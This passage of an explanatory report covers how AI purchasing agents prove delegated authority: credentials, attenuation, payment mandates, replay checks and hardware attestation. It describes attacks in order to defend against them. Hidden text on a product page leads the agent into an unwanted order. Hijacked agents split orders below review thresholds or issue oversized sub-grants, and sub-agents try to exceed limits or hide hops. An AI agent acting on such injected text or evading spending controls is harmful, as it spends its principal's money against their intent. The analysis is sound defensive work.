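South and colleagues discuss such an alternative, the W3C's verifiable credentials. With these, Alder's agent could show Birch only the facts Birch needs, and no central provider would have to take part in each check. Under OpenID Connect, the provider can learn which suppliers the agent deals with and how often. The agent may also have to sign in separately with each supplier, which becomes tedious when there are hundreds. If it skipped the sign-in and presented its tokens directly, Birch would be less sure that they were fresh. However, companies already run OpenID Connect and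 have well-tested software for renewing and cancelling tokens. South and colleagues expect mixtures of the two to be the most practical, which seems right for a company that already has a working login system.

### From plain language to access rules

The head of purchasing probably thinks of the agent's job as something like "keep the workshop stocked from our usual suppliers, and don't spend more than 12,000 on any one order". A language model can interpret that sentence, but South and colleagues consider such instructions too unreliable to be the only safeguard. Words like "usual" are ambiguous, and someone could trick the model into interpreting them loosely.

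They distinguish limits on tasks, such as restocking a workshop, from limits on resources, such as particular files, databases or supplier accounts. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits because it can list the allowed resources and block everything else, but it has no such list of the actions that count as restocking. They therefore make resource limits the foundation and treat the task description as guidance.

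A language model would help to write the limits. For example, a user might allow an agent to read and write files in a project's folders but not in those with financial data. The model turns this into a formal policy that names each folder, either in a general language for access rules, such as XACML, or in the system's own format. The user corrects the policy if necessary and approves it. Ordinary software then enforces the rules, so a later attack on the agent's language model cannot change them.

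The approval is the weak point. If the model drafts the rule "maximum 12,000 euros" for Alder, somebody has to notice that it doesn't specify whether this includes VAT. South and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may miss subtle errors, that long policies are harder to check and that an attacker may target the translation itself. They leave measuring the translation's reliability to future work. For a purchasing agent with three suppliers and two spending limits, the head of purchasing could write the rules herself in a few minutes. The translation would be more useful for an agent with access to thousands of files, but the rules for such an agent are also the hardest to review.

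### The credential and Birch's checks

A delegation credential for Alder's agent, on the lines that South and colleagues describe, might contain these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Credential number | A unique number for this grant |
| Principal | Alder's legal name and register number, with a hash of the head of purchasing's ID token |
| Agent | A hash of the agent-ID token, which includes the agent's public key |
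| Permitted action | Place purchase orders |
| Suppliers | Birch, Cedar and Elm |
| Limit per order | 12,000 euros |
| Limit per day | 20,000 euros |
| Passing on | Allowed, but only with equal or tighter limits |
| Validity | 1 October to 31 December |
| Status address | Where to ask whether Alder has withdrawn the grant |
| Signature | Made with the head of purchasing's private key over all the fields above |

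When the order for 9,000 euros arrives, Birch works through the evidence in this order:

1. It verifies the provider's signature on the ID token and decides whether it trusts that provider to know who works at Alder. It also needs to know that the head of purchasing may commit the company, perhaps from a company register.
2. It uses her public key to verify the signature on the credential. If anyone has changed 12,000 to 120,000, this check fails.
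3. It hashes the two tokens and compares the results with the hashes in the credential.
4. It sends the agent a fresh random number to sign. Someone who has copied the documents but not the agent's private key fails here.
5. It checks the dates and queries the status address.
6. It compares the order with the limits. The agent may place orders, Birch is on the list, and 9,000 is less than 12,000.

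An order for 15,000 euros would pass the first five checks and fail the last. Birch can now read the daily limit as well, but still can't check it.

Birch would not have shipped the disputed order if it had run these checks. The credential would also have simplified the lawsuit. South and colleagues expect verifiable grants to reduce the need to rely on apparent authority. A signed limit of 12,000 euros would make it hard for Birch to claim apparent authority for an order of 15,000, or for Alder to deny having authorised one for 9,000.

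Birch may take on some risk by agreeing to use such checks. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets parties agree on a security procedure for detecting errors. As South and colleagues explain, if one party skips the procedure and misses an error that the procedure would have caught, the other may be able to escape the consequences. An order above an agent's limit may not be an "error" in this sense, but Alder's lawyers would probably argue that it is.

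Some support for signed delegation comes from people who don't sell credentials. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a registry that ties each agent to a responsible person or company. Their proposal came out of a workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and elsewhere. The agent would carry a pseudonym, and its profile in the registry would state what it may do and who approved that. A counterparty could ignore the pseudonym and profile for a trivial transaction, or ask for the principal's name and proof of authorisation before a large transfer. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu believe the registry could start with existing and proposed standards, without new legislation.

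They also point out that agents, unlike people, can be copied. If the operator runs ten copies of Alder's agent with the same key, Birch sees one agent. Each copy may count only its own spending, so together they could spend up to 200,000 euros in a day without any copy registering a breach of the daily limit.

Use lags behind the proposals. The 2025 AI Agent Index, cited in *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), surveyed 30 deployed agent systems and found that only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. Signing requests is a much smaller step than presenting a chain of grants.

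### Passing on part of the authority

Agents often give part of a task to other agents. Suppose Alder's agent asks a sub-agent to buy packaging. Alder's agent signs a second credential that names the sub-agent's key, lists Birch as the only supplier and allows 3,000 euros per order until 6 p.m. Under a rule called attenuation, an agent may pass on less authority than it has, but never more.

The sub-agent then sends Birch an order for 5,000 euros, along with both credentials. Birch verifies Alder's grant to the agent and the agent's grant to the sub-agent, and confirms that the sub-agent holds the key named in the second one. Both signatures are valid. But the order has to satisfy every grant in the chain, so the most the sub-agent can spend is

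min(12,000, 3,000) = 3,000 euros,

and Birch refuses it.

The sub-agent could try to get around its 3,000-euro limit in several ways, but they all fail. If it changes 3,000 to 5,000 in its credential, the agent's signature no longer matches. If it signs itself a new credential for 5,000, the chain has a third grant, but the lowest limit in it is still 3,000. If it presents only the agent's credential, Birch will ask for a signature from the agent's key, which the sub-agent doesn't have. If the agent had tried to give the sub-agent a limit of 15,000 euros, Alder's limit of 12,000 would still apply.

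Attenuation works less well for totals. The agent could give ten sub-agents 3,000 euros each, and every chain would pass verification even though the orders together come to 30,000 euros, well over the daily limit. The agent can avoid this by dividing up the day's budget, but a supplier who sees only one chain can't tell whether it did. Naming a single supplier helps somewhat. If a sub-agent may buy only from Birch, Birch sees all its orders and could enforce a total for that sub-agent.

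Computer scientists worked out most of this long before AI agents existed. In the early 1990s, Butler Lampson, Martín Abadi and colleagues developed a logic based on the relation "speaks for". If A speaks for B, then whatever A says counts as a statement by B, and B can establish the relation by announcing it. This lets Birch reason from "this key signed the order" to "the agent placed the order" and then to "Alder placed the order". On its own, the relation gives A all of B's authority, which is too much for a purchasing agent. The logic therefore adds roles, which restrict what someone can say, and a way to express "the agent acting for Alder" that identifies both parties.

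SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure), from the late 1990s, attached permissions directly to keys, so that a verifier need not look up a name first. It also supplied a rule for combining grants. If Alder gives the agent permissions *P*₁ for the period *V*₁ and allows it to delegate, and the agent gives the sub-agent *P*₂ for *V*₂, the sub-agent ends up with

*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ during *V*₁ ∩ *V*₂,

that is, only what both grants allow, and only while both are valid. The minimum in the packaging example is this rule applied to spending limits.

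Macaroons, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, let the holder of a token add restrictions to it without contacting the issuer. The issuer starts with a secret key *k* and computes *t*₀ = MAC(*k*, *identifier*), where MAC is a keyed hash. To add a restriction, the holder computes *t*₁ = MAC(*t*₀, *restriction*) and passes on *t*₁ without *t*₀. The recipient can add more restrictions in the same way but can't remove the first, because it can't recover *t*₀ from *t*₁. Only someone who has *k* can check the result, so Birch would be the natural issuer. It could give Alder a macaroon when Alder opens an account, which suits regular customers better than strangers.

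### Who signs, and when

OAuth has a standard for exchanging one token for another, which can record that one party is acting for another. According to Dalugoda, each exchange requires a reachable authorisation server and produces a new token. A draft submitted to the IETF in April 2026 would add signed receipts for each step, so that recipients don't have to rely solely on whoever issued the latest token. Two newer designs put more of the delegation chain's history into records the parties can check themselves.

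Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) comes from Helixar, the company Dalugoda works for. In version 0.1, an issuer signs a token at the start of a session. The token identifies the human who authorised the work and describes the scope, partly in free text and partly in settings such as whether the agent may use the network. When an agent hands work to another, the token gains an entry, or hop, with the agent's identifier, the time and a short summary of the action. The signature on hop *n* is

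*s*ₙ = Sign(*issuer's key*, [*root signature*, *hop*₁, …, *hop*ₙ₋₁, *new hop*]).

Each signature covers everything before it, so nobody can alter an earlier hop without invalidating the later signatures. In this construction, however, someone can remove hops from the end and leave a shorter chain that still passes verification, so a sub-agent could hide that it was involved.

The verifier needs the issuer's public key, the current time and the current session's identifier, but no network connection. This is convenient among agents in one system, but Birch, as an outsider, would first have to get the session identifier from somebody.

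The issuer's key signs every hop in version 0.1. As Dalugoda acknowledges, a valid signature therefore shows that the issuer recorded a hand-off, not that the named agent made it. If the operator is the issuer, Birch must again trust the operator's records. Dalugoda planned a separate key for each agent in version 0.2. A revised Internet-Draft, Dalugoda's *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)*, followed on 6 October 2026.

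HDP version 0.1 would also let the packaging order through. The scope is fixed at the first signature, so the 3,000-euro limit could appear only in a hop's summary, which none of the seven verification steps compares with an order. Dalugoda acknowledges this and leaves enforcement to the application.

The Delegation Receipt Protocol centres on the user's key. It is an individual submission, not an adopted standard, as Nelson acknowledges in *Individual Submission*, an email to an IETF mailing list. In the June 2026 version, Nelson's *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, the operator first shows the user its instructions for the agent and the proposed limits. The user then reviews and signs a record of the permitted and forbidden actions, the period of validity and a hash of the operator's instructions. The signed record goes into an append-only log, a public list where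 people can add entries but cannot remove them unnoticed. The agent may not act until the log has confirmed the entry.

If the operator later changes the agent's instructions, the hash no longer matches and the verifier refuses further actions. This addresses a weakness in Alder's position as a customer that rents its agent. But the check works only if the verifier receives the instructions the agent is following. A dishonest operator could give the verifier the old instructions and the agent new ones. The abstract of the first draft, from April 2026, claimed that the protocol "removes the operator as a trusted third party". Nelson has since softened this to reducing reliance on the operator. The current draft acknowledges that compromised software could obtain an approval and then ignore its limits, and adds hardware attestation and operating system controls to prevent that.

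| | HDP version 0.1 | Delegation Receipt Protocol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the original signature covers | The human's identity, the session and the scope | Permitted and forbidden actions, validity and a hash of the operator's instructions |
| Who signs | The issuer signs the grant and every hand-off | The user signs the original grant, and a delegating agent signs its link to the next |
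| When | At the start of a session and at each hand-off | Before the agent acts, with a log entry |
| Limits after a hand-off | The original scope still applies | Each grant must be strictly narrower than the one before |

The Delegation Receipt Protocol therefore does provide attenuation, but awkwardly, because an agent can't pass on exactly the authority it has, even when that would be harmless. The draft also describes permissions as pairs of an operation and a resource, such as writing to a calendar, with no obvious place for a sum of money. Alder and Birch would have to agree on an extension before the protocol could block the order for 5,000 euros.

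Longer chains have a more serious problem, because the required check compares a grant's permissions only with those of its immediate parent. Suppose the parties have added spending limits, and someone hijacks Alder's agent. The agent issues a sub-agent a grant for 50,000 euros, and the sub-agent issues another agent a grant for 40,000. If only the last agent places orders, its grant passes the check because 40,000 is less than 50,000, and the 50,000 is never compared with Alder's limit of 12,000. Nelson has the verifier check each grant fully only when an agent presents it for use, and no agent presents the one for 50,000. Birch could catch this by checking every link, as in the packaging example.

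Measurements of verification time and token size are scarce. Dalugoda states that verifying a ten-hop chain takes less than two milliseconds and that such a token is about 4 to 8 kilobytes, but does not report the hardware or test procedure. The time is plausible, because eleven signature checks at Dalugoda's figure of under 100 microseconds each would take less than 1.1 milliseconds. Dalugoda's time does not include Birch's other work, such as asking a provider about the head of purchasing, which would often take longer than all the signature checks together.

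Nelson counts the extra work of longer chains in steps instead. Each additional hand-off requires the verifier to retrieve another grant, verify another signature and compare another set of permissions. The software is at an early stage. Nelson's company, Authproof, reports that its prototype passes 1,305 tests, which show that the code does what its developers expect but do not measure its speed or resistance to attack. The prototype simulates the hardware attestation.

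### Valid authority for the wrong purchase

Suppose hidden text on a supplier's product page causes Alder's agent to order 9,000 euros' worth of drill bits from Birch, though the workshop already has plenty. The head of purchasing signed the credential, the agent holds its key, and the order is within the limit, so the order passes all six of Birch's checks. The chain shows that Alder granted the power to place such orders, but not that this order serves the purpose for which Alder granted it.

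Both newer designs have this limitation. Nelson gives the example of a user who lets an agent write to a calendar without meaning to let it delete every event. Dalugoda notes that an attacker could get a legitimate agent to record a genuine hop with a misleading summary, which the protocol alone cannot detect.

Nelson tries to narrow the gap in two ways. The first is to run the agent in a simulation before the user grants anything, and to propose permissions based on what it tries to do. This would stop Alder from granting access that the agent never uses, but the agent could still buy drill bits because it needs to place orders. The draft also has a guided mode that approves the permissions automatically, which defeats much of the purpose of asking the user. The second way is to have the user list trusted sources of instructions, so that the verifier can refuse an action prompted by a product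 page. But the verifier has to learn the source from the software that runs the agent, and an action that carries no source passes the check.

Alder could add a field to the credential that says "for restocking the workshop only". Birch would then know the purpose but not what is on Alder's shelves, so it could recognize only the most obvious violations. Someone at Alder could instead look at the drill bits and sign that exact order, though this would take some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

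## The case for proving authority for each transaction

The order for drill bits was accepted because a standing grant covers every order within its limits. If someone hijacked the agent on the first day of Alder's three-month credential and nobody noticed, the daily limit would still let them spend up to 1.84 million euros before the credential expired. Many payment and identity companies consider such grants too loose and want proof, at the time of each payment, that Alder authorised that specific order, price and bank account.

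European payment rules already apply this principle to people. When a customer approves an online payment, the authentication code has to be specific to the amount and the payee. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this to every important term of a transaction. The white paper describes a design but reports no tests, and all five authors are executives of ChainIT, which sells identity and payment services. It argues that approvals were vulnerable before agents existed, because somebody could change a supplier's bank account after a finance director approved the invoice and before the money went out. A clerk might notice the unfamiliar account, but when an agent handles the payment, there may be nobody to notice it.

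### From an order to a single-use credential

Suppose the agent orders 9,000 euros of goods from Birch and has to pay in advance. In ChainIT's design the payment goes through roughly these steps:

1. The agent writes down the terms in a fixed form: payer, payee, bank account, amount, currency, a hash of the invoice, an expiry time and a random number that it uses only once (a nonce).
2. Alder's control software hashes the result. This hash is the transaction digest.
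3. A policy engine, which is ordinary software that applies Alder's rules, checks the terms and sets aside 9,000 euros of the day's budget.
4. If the rules require it, the head of purchasing reviews the terms and approves the digest. Otherwise the policy engine's decision is the approval.
5. The software issues a single-use credential that contains the digest, names the one component that may accept it and expires within minutes.
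6. That component, the enforcement point, computes the digest again from the payment instruction it is about to send. If the digests match and nobody has used the credential before, it marks the credential as used and sends the payment.

The fixed form is necessary because "9,000.00 EUR" and "EUR 9000" are the same amount but give different hashes. Everyone who computes the digest has to agree on decimals, time formats, the order of the fields and how to handle empty ones. The nonce gives two otherwise identical orders different digests, so approval of one doesn't cover the other. Existing bank and card systems don't generally accept credentials like this, as Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge, so Alder's bank or payment company would have to add the check in step 6.

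In symbols, the head of purchasing or the policy engine approves

*d* = Hash(*payer*, *payee*, *account*, *amount*, *currency*, *invoice hash*, *expiry*, *nonce*).

If someone then replaces Birch's bank account with a fraudster's or raises the amount, the enforcement point computes a digest *d*′ that differs from *d* and refuses to pay. Alder would have to start again with the new terms, which would give the head of purchasing a second chance to notice the strange account.

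None of this helps if the fraudster got the false account into the invoice before she approved it. She also can't read a digest, so she reads the terms on a screen and relies on the software to hash what it displays. Security engineers call this the "what you see is what you sign" problem. Blackburn and colleagues' claim that the person approves "the instruction, not a screen" is true only when the screen matches the instruction.

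Single use creates a problem if the connection fails after the enforcement point sends the payment but before the bank answers. Sending the payment again might pay Birch twice, but giving up might leave Birch unpaid. ChainIT's design requires the enforcement point to check with the bank whether the payment went through, using its reference number, before doing either.

### Two orders at the same moment

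Orders can together exceed a limit even if the software checks each one exactly. Suppose Alder has 20,000 euros left for the day, and two copies of its agent submit orders of 12,000 euros at the same moment, one to Birch and one to Cedar. If the software only reads the balance before it pays, both orders can pass the check before either payment reduces the balance.

| | Read the balance, then pay | Reserve the money, then pay |
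|---|---|---|
| Start | 20,000 euros left | 20,000 euros left |
| Order to Birch | 12,000 is less than 20,000, so it passes | Reserves 12,000, which leaves 8,000 |
| Order to Cedar | 12,000 is less than 20,000, so it passes | 12,000 is more than 8,000, so the software refuses it |
| Total spent | 24,000 euros | 12,000 euros |

The software has to compare the amount with the balance and deduct it in one indivisible step, called an atomic operation. Otherwise two reservations could collide in the same way as the two payments. If the order to Birch falls through, the 12,000 euros return to the budget.

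A signature can't track spending, because a signed grant looks the same before and after someone has spent against it. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (2026), an IETF Internet-Draft, therefore combines the signed grant with a stored balance. If it is unclear whether a payment went through, the money counts as spent. The draft also treats delegation as a transfer of budget instead of a copy. In the case of the ten sub-agents that each received 3,000 euros from a budget of 20,000, the first six grants would use up 18,000, and the seventh sub-agent could get at most 2,000.

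The weakness of a stored balance is that there can be only one copy. If the operator and Alder's bank each kept a balance of 20,000 euros, together they would let through 40,000. IETF's *Evidence Challenge* (2026), another Internet-Draft, explicitly leaves this problem unsolved for gateways that different companies run. Alder could split the budget between the operator and the bank, with 12,000 euros for one and 8,000 for the other, but they would then refuse some orders that the full budget could cover. Either way, Birch has to trust whoever keeps the balance.

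An attacker could also use reservations to obstruct Alder, by making a hijacked agent reserve the whole day's budget for orders that it never completes. Making reservations expire after a few minutes would limit this. Contributors to *ERC-8380*, a draft standard for single-use agent credentials on the Ethereum blockchain, identified a similar problem: the easiest attack is to use up the credential so that the genuine order fails. *ERC-8380* limits how many times a credential can execute but not how much it can spend in total, so Alder would still need a separate budget.

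### What the signatures cover

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is the best-documented design for purchases by agents. It uses two signed authorisations, called mandates. Birch signs a description of the cart and its price. A hash of this signed checkout is included in both the Checkout Mandate, which Birch verifies, and the Payment Mandate, which is sent to the companies that handle the payment. If anyone attaches the payment to a different cart, the hashes no longer match. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires Birch to use a signature scheme with a random component. Without that component, a payment company could work out what was in the cart by hashing likely carts and looking for a match.

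If the user is present, they approve the final cart and the payment on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software rather than a language model. According to the specification, a normal web checkout would often be enough in this case. AP2 adds more when the user is away. The user signs open mandates in advance, which name the agent's public key and set conditions such as permitted merchants and a budget. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs closed mandates for that exact cart, and Birch and the payment companies check them against the conditions. AP2's autonomous mode therefore still depends on a kind of standing grant, though the specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task.

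Verifiable Intent is similar. Mastercard developed it with Google and plans to build it into its Agent Pay service. Legal Context Protocol describes a first layer, signed by an issuer, that ties a consumer's identity to a payment instrument for about a year, and a second layer that the consumer signs. If the consumer confirms the final values, these two layers are enough and the agent only forwards them. In autonomous mode, the consumer sets limits, and the agent chooses the products and adds a third layer for the purchase.

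Proof launched x401, its wallet-based protocol, in June 2026, and said in an October announcement in PYMNTS that it was in production for wire transfers, itemised purchases and payment mandates. x401 reached ChatGPT's app directory in November. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* explains that the agent there shows the user each requested action, the user approves it with a biometric check, and a hardware-protected key signs the terms. x401 can work alongside the other designs because Proof's service can sign AP2 authorisations.

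The strength of Birch's evidence depends on whose key signs Alder's approval. AP2 accepts either the user's own key or, if the recipient trusts the agent's provider, the provider's key. With the provider's key, Birch receives a statement signed by a company like Alder's operator that Alder approved the order. That is better evidence than an unsigned statement, but it still depends on the operator's honesty. ChainIT's single-use credential similarly depends on keys that ChainIT controls. x401 looks stronger because, according to Proof, the customer gives approval on their own device, but Birch still needs an issuer it trusts to confirm who the customer is.

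The designs also try to limit what each party learns. In AP2's autonomous mode, Birch can see that it is on Alder's list of permitted merchants without seeing that Cedar and Elm are on it too. With Verifiable Intent, no single participant sees the full record, according to Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments*. Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization* lists facts that a website can request one at a time, including a person's authority to sign for an organisation. That authority is probably the most useful fact for Birch, which has little need to know the age or nationality of Alder's head of purchasing.

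| | Who signs | What the approval covers | What the recipient learns | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 version 0.2 | The user or the agent's provider, and in autonomous mode also the agent | The merchant's signed checkout and the payment for it | The merchant sees the cart and the conditions that apply to it. Payment companies see the amount and a hash of the cart | Academic studies in simulations and on a purpose-built test system |
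| Verifiable Intent | The issuer and the user. In autonomous mode the agent adds a layer | The final values, or limits and a purchase within them | Only the part of the record that concerns it | Unclear |
| x401 | The customer's wallet | The amount, the recipient and the other terms on display | The identity facts it requested and the approved terms | Audits of Proof's identity service and certificate authority, but not of x401 |
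| ChainIT | Human approvers where the policy requires them. ChainIT signs the credential | A digest of all material terms | The decision and the proof it needs, without the underlying records | None in the white paper |

### Using the same mandate twice

The most detailed test of the idea concerns AP2's first version, from 2025. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a valid mandate is presented more than once or in the wrong place. They work for eBay, which would receive such mandates.

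The same mandate may arrive twice without an attacker, because agents often repeat a request when they get no answer, or run several tasks at once. Developers also log agents' traffic to find errors, and someone with access to a log could copy a mandate that is still valid and send it again or redirect it to another merchant. The signature remains valid in all these cases. Lan and colleagues found that AP2 did not require verifiers to keep track of which mandates they had already accepted, or to check strictly that a mandate had reached the intended merchant. AP2 left both tasks to the companies that deploy it.

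They built a verifier that sits between agents and merchants and adds these two checks. For the first, it computes

*H* = SHA-256(*task*, *agent*, *merchant*, *scope*)

from the incoming request and compares the result with a hash inside the signed mandate. A mandate for a purchase from Cedar therefore fails at Birch. For the second check, the verifier looks up the mandate's nonce in a register and adds it if it is new, in one atomic step. If the nonce is already there, the verifier refuses the request.

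The experiments used simulated agents and a mock merchant, and compared four versions of the verifier:

| Checks | Same mandate sent twice to one merchant | Mandate redirected to another merchant or task |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepts | Accepts |
| With the context hash | Accepts | Refuses |
| With the nonce register | Refuses | Accepts |
| With both | Refuses | Refuses |

The version with both checks stopped 100% of the attacks and the basic version stopped none. These figures are less impressive than they sound because Lan and colleagues built the basic version without either check, so it could not catch a repeated or redirected mandate. The comparison of the separate checks is more informative. A nonce register alone fails against redirection because a stolen mandate may reach the wrong merchant before anyone has used it at the right one.

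The checks also used few computing resources. At 10,000 requests per second, verification took just under 4 milliseconds on average, of which the two new checks accounted for about 1.2. The register needed at most 12 megabytes, but each run in that test lasted only ten seconds and so could produce no more than about 100,000 nonces. Keeping each nonce for 60 seconds, as the design proposes, would mean holding 600,000 at the same rate and would need around 72 megabytes, which is still very little for a server.

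Google released version 0.2 of AP2 in April 2026 with defences against replay. In the examples in the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a closed mandate contains a nonce and names its intended recipient, and its hash ties it to one merchant's signed checkout. Lan and colleagues' redirection results should therefore not be assumed to apply to the current version.

An agent could still reuse an open mandate. Suppose the head of purchasing signs one for a single purchase of up to 12,000 euros, and the agent uses it at Birch and Cedar simultaneously. The two closed mandates have different nonces and carts, so neither is a copy of the other. AP2 forbids the agent from reusing an open mandate unless the first attempt was rejected, but this rule depends on the agent obeying it, and the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. The company that supplies the payment credentials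 is better placed to prevent the second purchase, if it handles both payments and keeps a record of the first.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) studied version 0.2 on their own test system because they found no complete public deployment. They also demonstrated attacks that manipulate the agent before anyone signs. Neither a nonce nor a digest can detect these attacks.

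### Too many approvals

Under the strictest form of this position, a person would approve every digest. Suppose Alder's agent places 60 orders a day. If the head of purchasing spends two minutes on each, she loses two hours a day, which might defeat the purpose of having an agent. If she spends ten seconds on each, the task takes only ten minutes, but she will hardly read the orders. Because nearly all of them will be fine, she will come to see reading them as a waste of time.

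People respond to other security prompts the same way. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt reported in *Alice in Warningland* (2013) that users clicked through about 70% of Google Chrome's warnings about faulty website certificates. They clicked through only a third of similar warnings in Firefox, so the design of the prompt seems to matter a good deal. Attackers can also exploit fatigue. In 2022 an intruder who had a contractor's password for Uber's systems sent repeated login requests until the contractor accepted one. Buyers may be more careful when approving purchases, since they have more reason to care about 9,000 euros than about a certificate, but they will probably pay less attention to the sixtieth order of the day than to the first.

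A tired approver can also weaken Alder's legal position. Her signature on the exact terms is strong evidence that Alder agreed to them, whether or not she read them. Without the signature, Alder could argue that its agent had exceeded its authority.

Most of the designs therefore save human approval for unusual cases. Blackburn and colleagues write that asking a person to confirm every transaction would make the delegation meaningless. In their scheme, the policy engine approves payments to known suppliers below a threshold. Payments that involve a new payee, a changed bank account or a larger amount go to a person with authority to approve them. That approval covers one transaction and does not expand the agent's standing powers. According to Biometric Update, the security company HYPR likewise asks a human supervisor to approve only sensitive operations. Merchants can sometimes require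 human approval too. An AP2 merchant can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final cart, and The Paypers reports that Verifiable Intent gives merchants enough information to judge whether they need further confirmation.

But approval by policy brings back much of the looseness of a standing grant. Suppose Alder sends every order above 5,000 euros to the head of purchasing, who reviews three of the 60 orders. Someone who hijacks the agent and knows the threshold can order four lots of drill bits for 4,900 euros each. The 19,600 total is within the daily budget, so the policy engine approves all four digests. Each credential then proves that the order met Alder's rules, but Birch could have established most of that from the standing credential.

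The digests still give Alder some protection. Nobody can redirect an approved payment to another bank account or collect it twice, and the orders together cannot exceed 20,000 euros. This may justify the effort for a company that mainly fears invoice fraud, but it does little to stop an agent from buying the wrong things from legitimate suppliers.

Alder could improve matters by having the policy engine send a random tenth of the smaller orders to the head of purchasing before payment. This would add about six orders a day, or 12 minutes at two minutes each. She could deal with them in one sitting, as long as her approval names each digest separately. The chance that she would see at least one of the four drill bit orders is

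1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%,

and if the hijacker repeated the trick every day for a working week it would rise to about 88%. She would still have to recognise that the workshop had enough drill bits.

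## The case for hardware evidence of what ran

When Alder's policy engine approves an order without human review, the approval is only as reliable as the software that produced it. Suppose the operator installs an update that accidentally switches off the daily limit. The engine still has its signing key, so it approves 40,000 euros of orders in one day, all with valid signatures. Birch has no way to notice the error, and Alder finds out when the invoices arrive.

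Supporters of hardware evidence conclude that proof of permission is not enough, and that the relying party should also know which software acted and which policies it was applying. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi (TII, 2026) argues, much as OPAQUE does, that controlling the infrastructure doesn't establish what ran on it. TII has a stake in the answer because it helped to develop a format for such evidence, but an update like Tuesday's is an ordinary mishap. Because the operator controls the machine's files, logs and operating system, the evidence has to come from something the operator can't easily alter, usually the processor.

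### Remote attestation, step by step

Suppose the operator runs the agent's code and the policy engine in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that shields a running program from the machine's owner. Remote attestation lets somebody elsewhere find out what is running there:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
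2. When the program loads, the chip hashes it. This hash is the measurement, *m*.
3. The program creates a key pair for signing orders and keeps the private key in the protected memory.
4. Someone who wants evidence sends a nonce. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the program's new public key.
5. A verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares *m* with a list of expected values.
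6. Birch receives the verifier's result and decides whether to ship.

In symbols, the report is

*q* = Sign(*chip key*, [*m*, *nonce*, Hash(*program's public key*)]).

The last item, the public key, links the report to the orders. Without it, the operator could run the approved program on one machine to produce the report and send orders from another. An order that verifies under that key must have come from the program the chip measured, unless someone has extracted the private key.

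Tuesday's update would change the program and so change *m* to a value not on the list. But if the daily limit is in a settings file that the program reads after it starts, changing the limit does not change *m*. The program then has to hash the file and sign the result, and the verifier has to know which settings are acceptable.

IETF's *RFC 9334* sets out the standard architecture, which has three roles. The operator's machine is the attester, Birch is the relying party, and the verifier can be a chip company, a cloud company, an independent service or Birch itself. The verifier has its own role because a parts supplier is unlikely to know which hashes and versions of a chip's internal software are good. The operator can get a signed result from the verifier and show it with each order, like a passport, or Birch can forward the chip's report to a verifier it chooses. The passport method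 is quicker, but forwarding lets Birch decide whom to trust. Either way, Birch ultimately relies on the chip and the company that made it, which are the root of trust.

The list of expected values needs a source too. If the operator writes it, a match shows only that the operator is running what it said it would run. That is still useful if, for example, an auditor examined version 4.2 in June, because Birch can check in October that version 4.2 approved its order. It would be better if the operator published the source code, so that others could build the program themselves and see whether they get the same hash. Alder has more reason than Birch to do this, because the policy engine protects Alder's money, so hardware evidence may be most valuable to a principal who rents its agent.

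MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, warns in its *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* that most attestation schemes verify trust only when a machine boots, although an attacker can compromise the workload later. If someone exploits a flaw in version 4.2 an hour after it starts, the chip can keep reporting the measurement taken when the program loaded. MITRE proposes checking continuously instead.

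The operator's hardware evidence also can't cover a language model rented from a provider over the internet, because the operator's chip never loads the model and so can't measure it. The provider would have to run the model on protected hardware and pass on the evidence. Recent graphics processors can do this for large models, and *VET Your Agent* estimates a slowdown of at most about 30%. According to the same paper, getting large providers to change how they serve their models is infeasible in most cases.

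### Receipts and append-only logs

Attestation identifies the program, but to find out what it did at a given time, Birch or Alder needs receipts and needs to know that nobody has removed any.

Suppose the agent orders 12,000 euros of goods from Cedar at nine and 9,000 from Birch at ten. Together they break the daily limit by 1,000 euros, and the operator would like the first receipt to disappear. A hash chain makes this harder. Each receipt includes the hash of everything before it:

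*h*ₙ = Hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, *receipt*ₙ).

If the operator deletes or edits Cedar's receipt, the hash in Birch's receipt no longer matches. But an operator that holds the receipt key can rewrite the chain from nine o'clock onwards and re-sign it. It can also remove receipts from the end of the chain, as a sub-agent can with HDP's hops.

The remedy is to enter each receipt's hash promptly in an append-only log that someone else runs. The log uses a structure called a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, called the root. To show that Birch's receipt is in a log of a million entries, the log's operator supplies about 20 hashes, from which Birch can recompute the root. When the log grows, the operator can also supply a short proof that the new root still covers every old entry, so anyone who saved an earlier root can detect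 a deletion. The operator could still show Alder and Birch different versions of the log, so they need to compare roots from time to time or have someone do it for them.

Birch can't add up the day's spending from a log of hashes, because the hashes don't show the amounts. The log also contains only what reached it. The developer Khare acknowledges this second limit for AgentTrace, a tool that can add a hash chain to the events it captures.

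Several receipt formats are in preparation. *AIR v1* (2026), an Internet-Draft, covers a single answer from a model and ties the model's identity to hashes of the input and output. Each receipt is only signed evidence, so a verifier still has to appraise the underlying attestation before anyone can conclude that the answer came from protected hardware. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), another Internet-Draft, covers whole agent conversations. Its goals include helping investigators find unauthorised tool calls and mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions. A record of a whole conversation would be more informative than a receipt for each order, but Alder would have more commercial secrets to protect.

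### What a TRACE record contains

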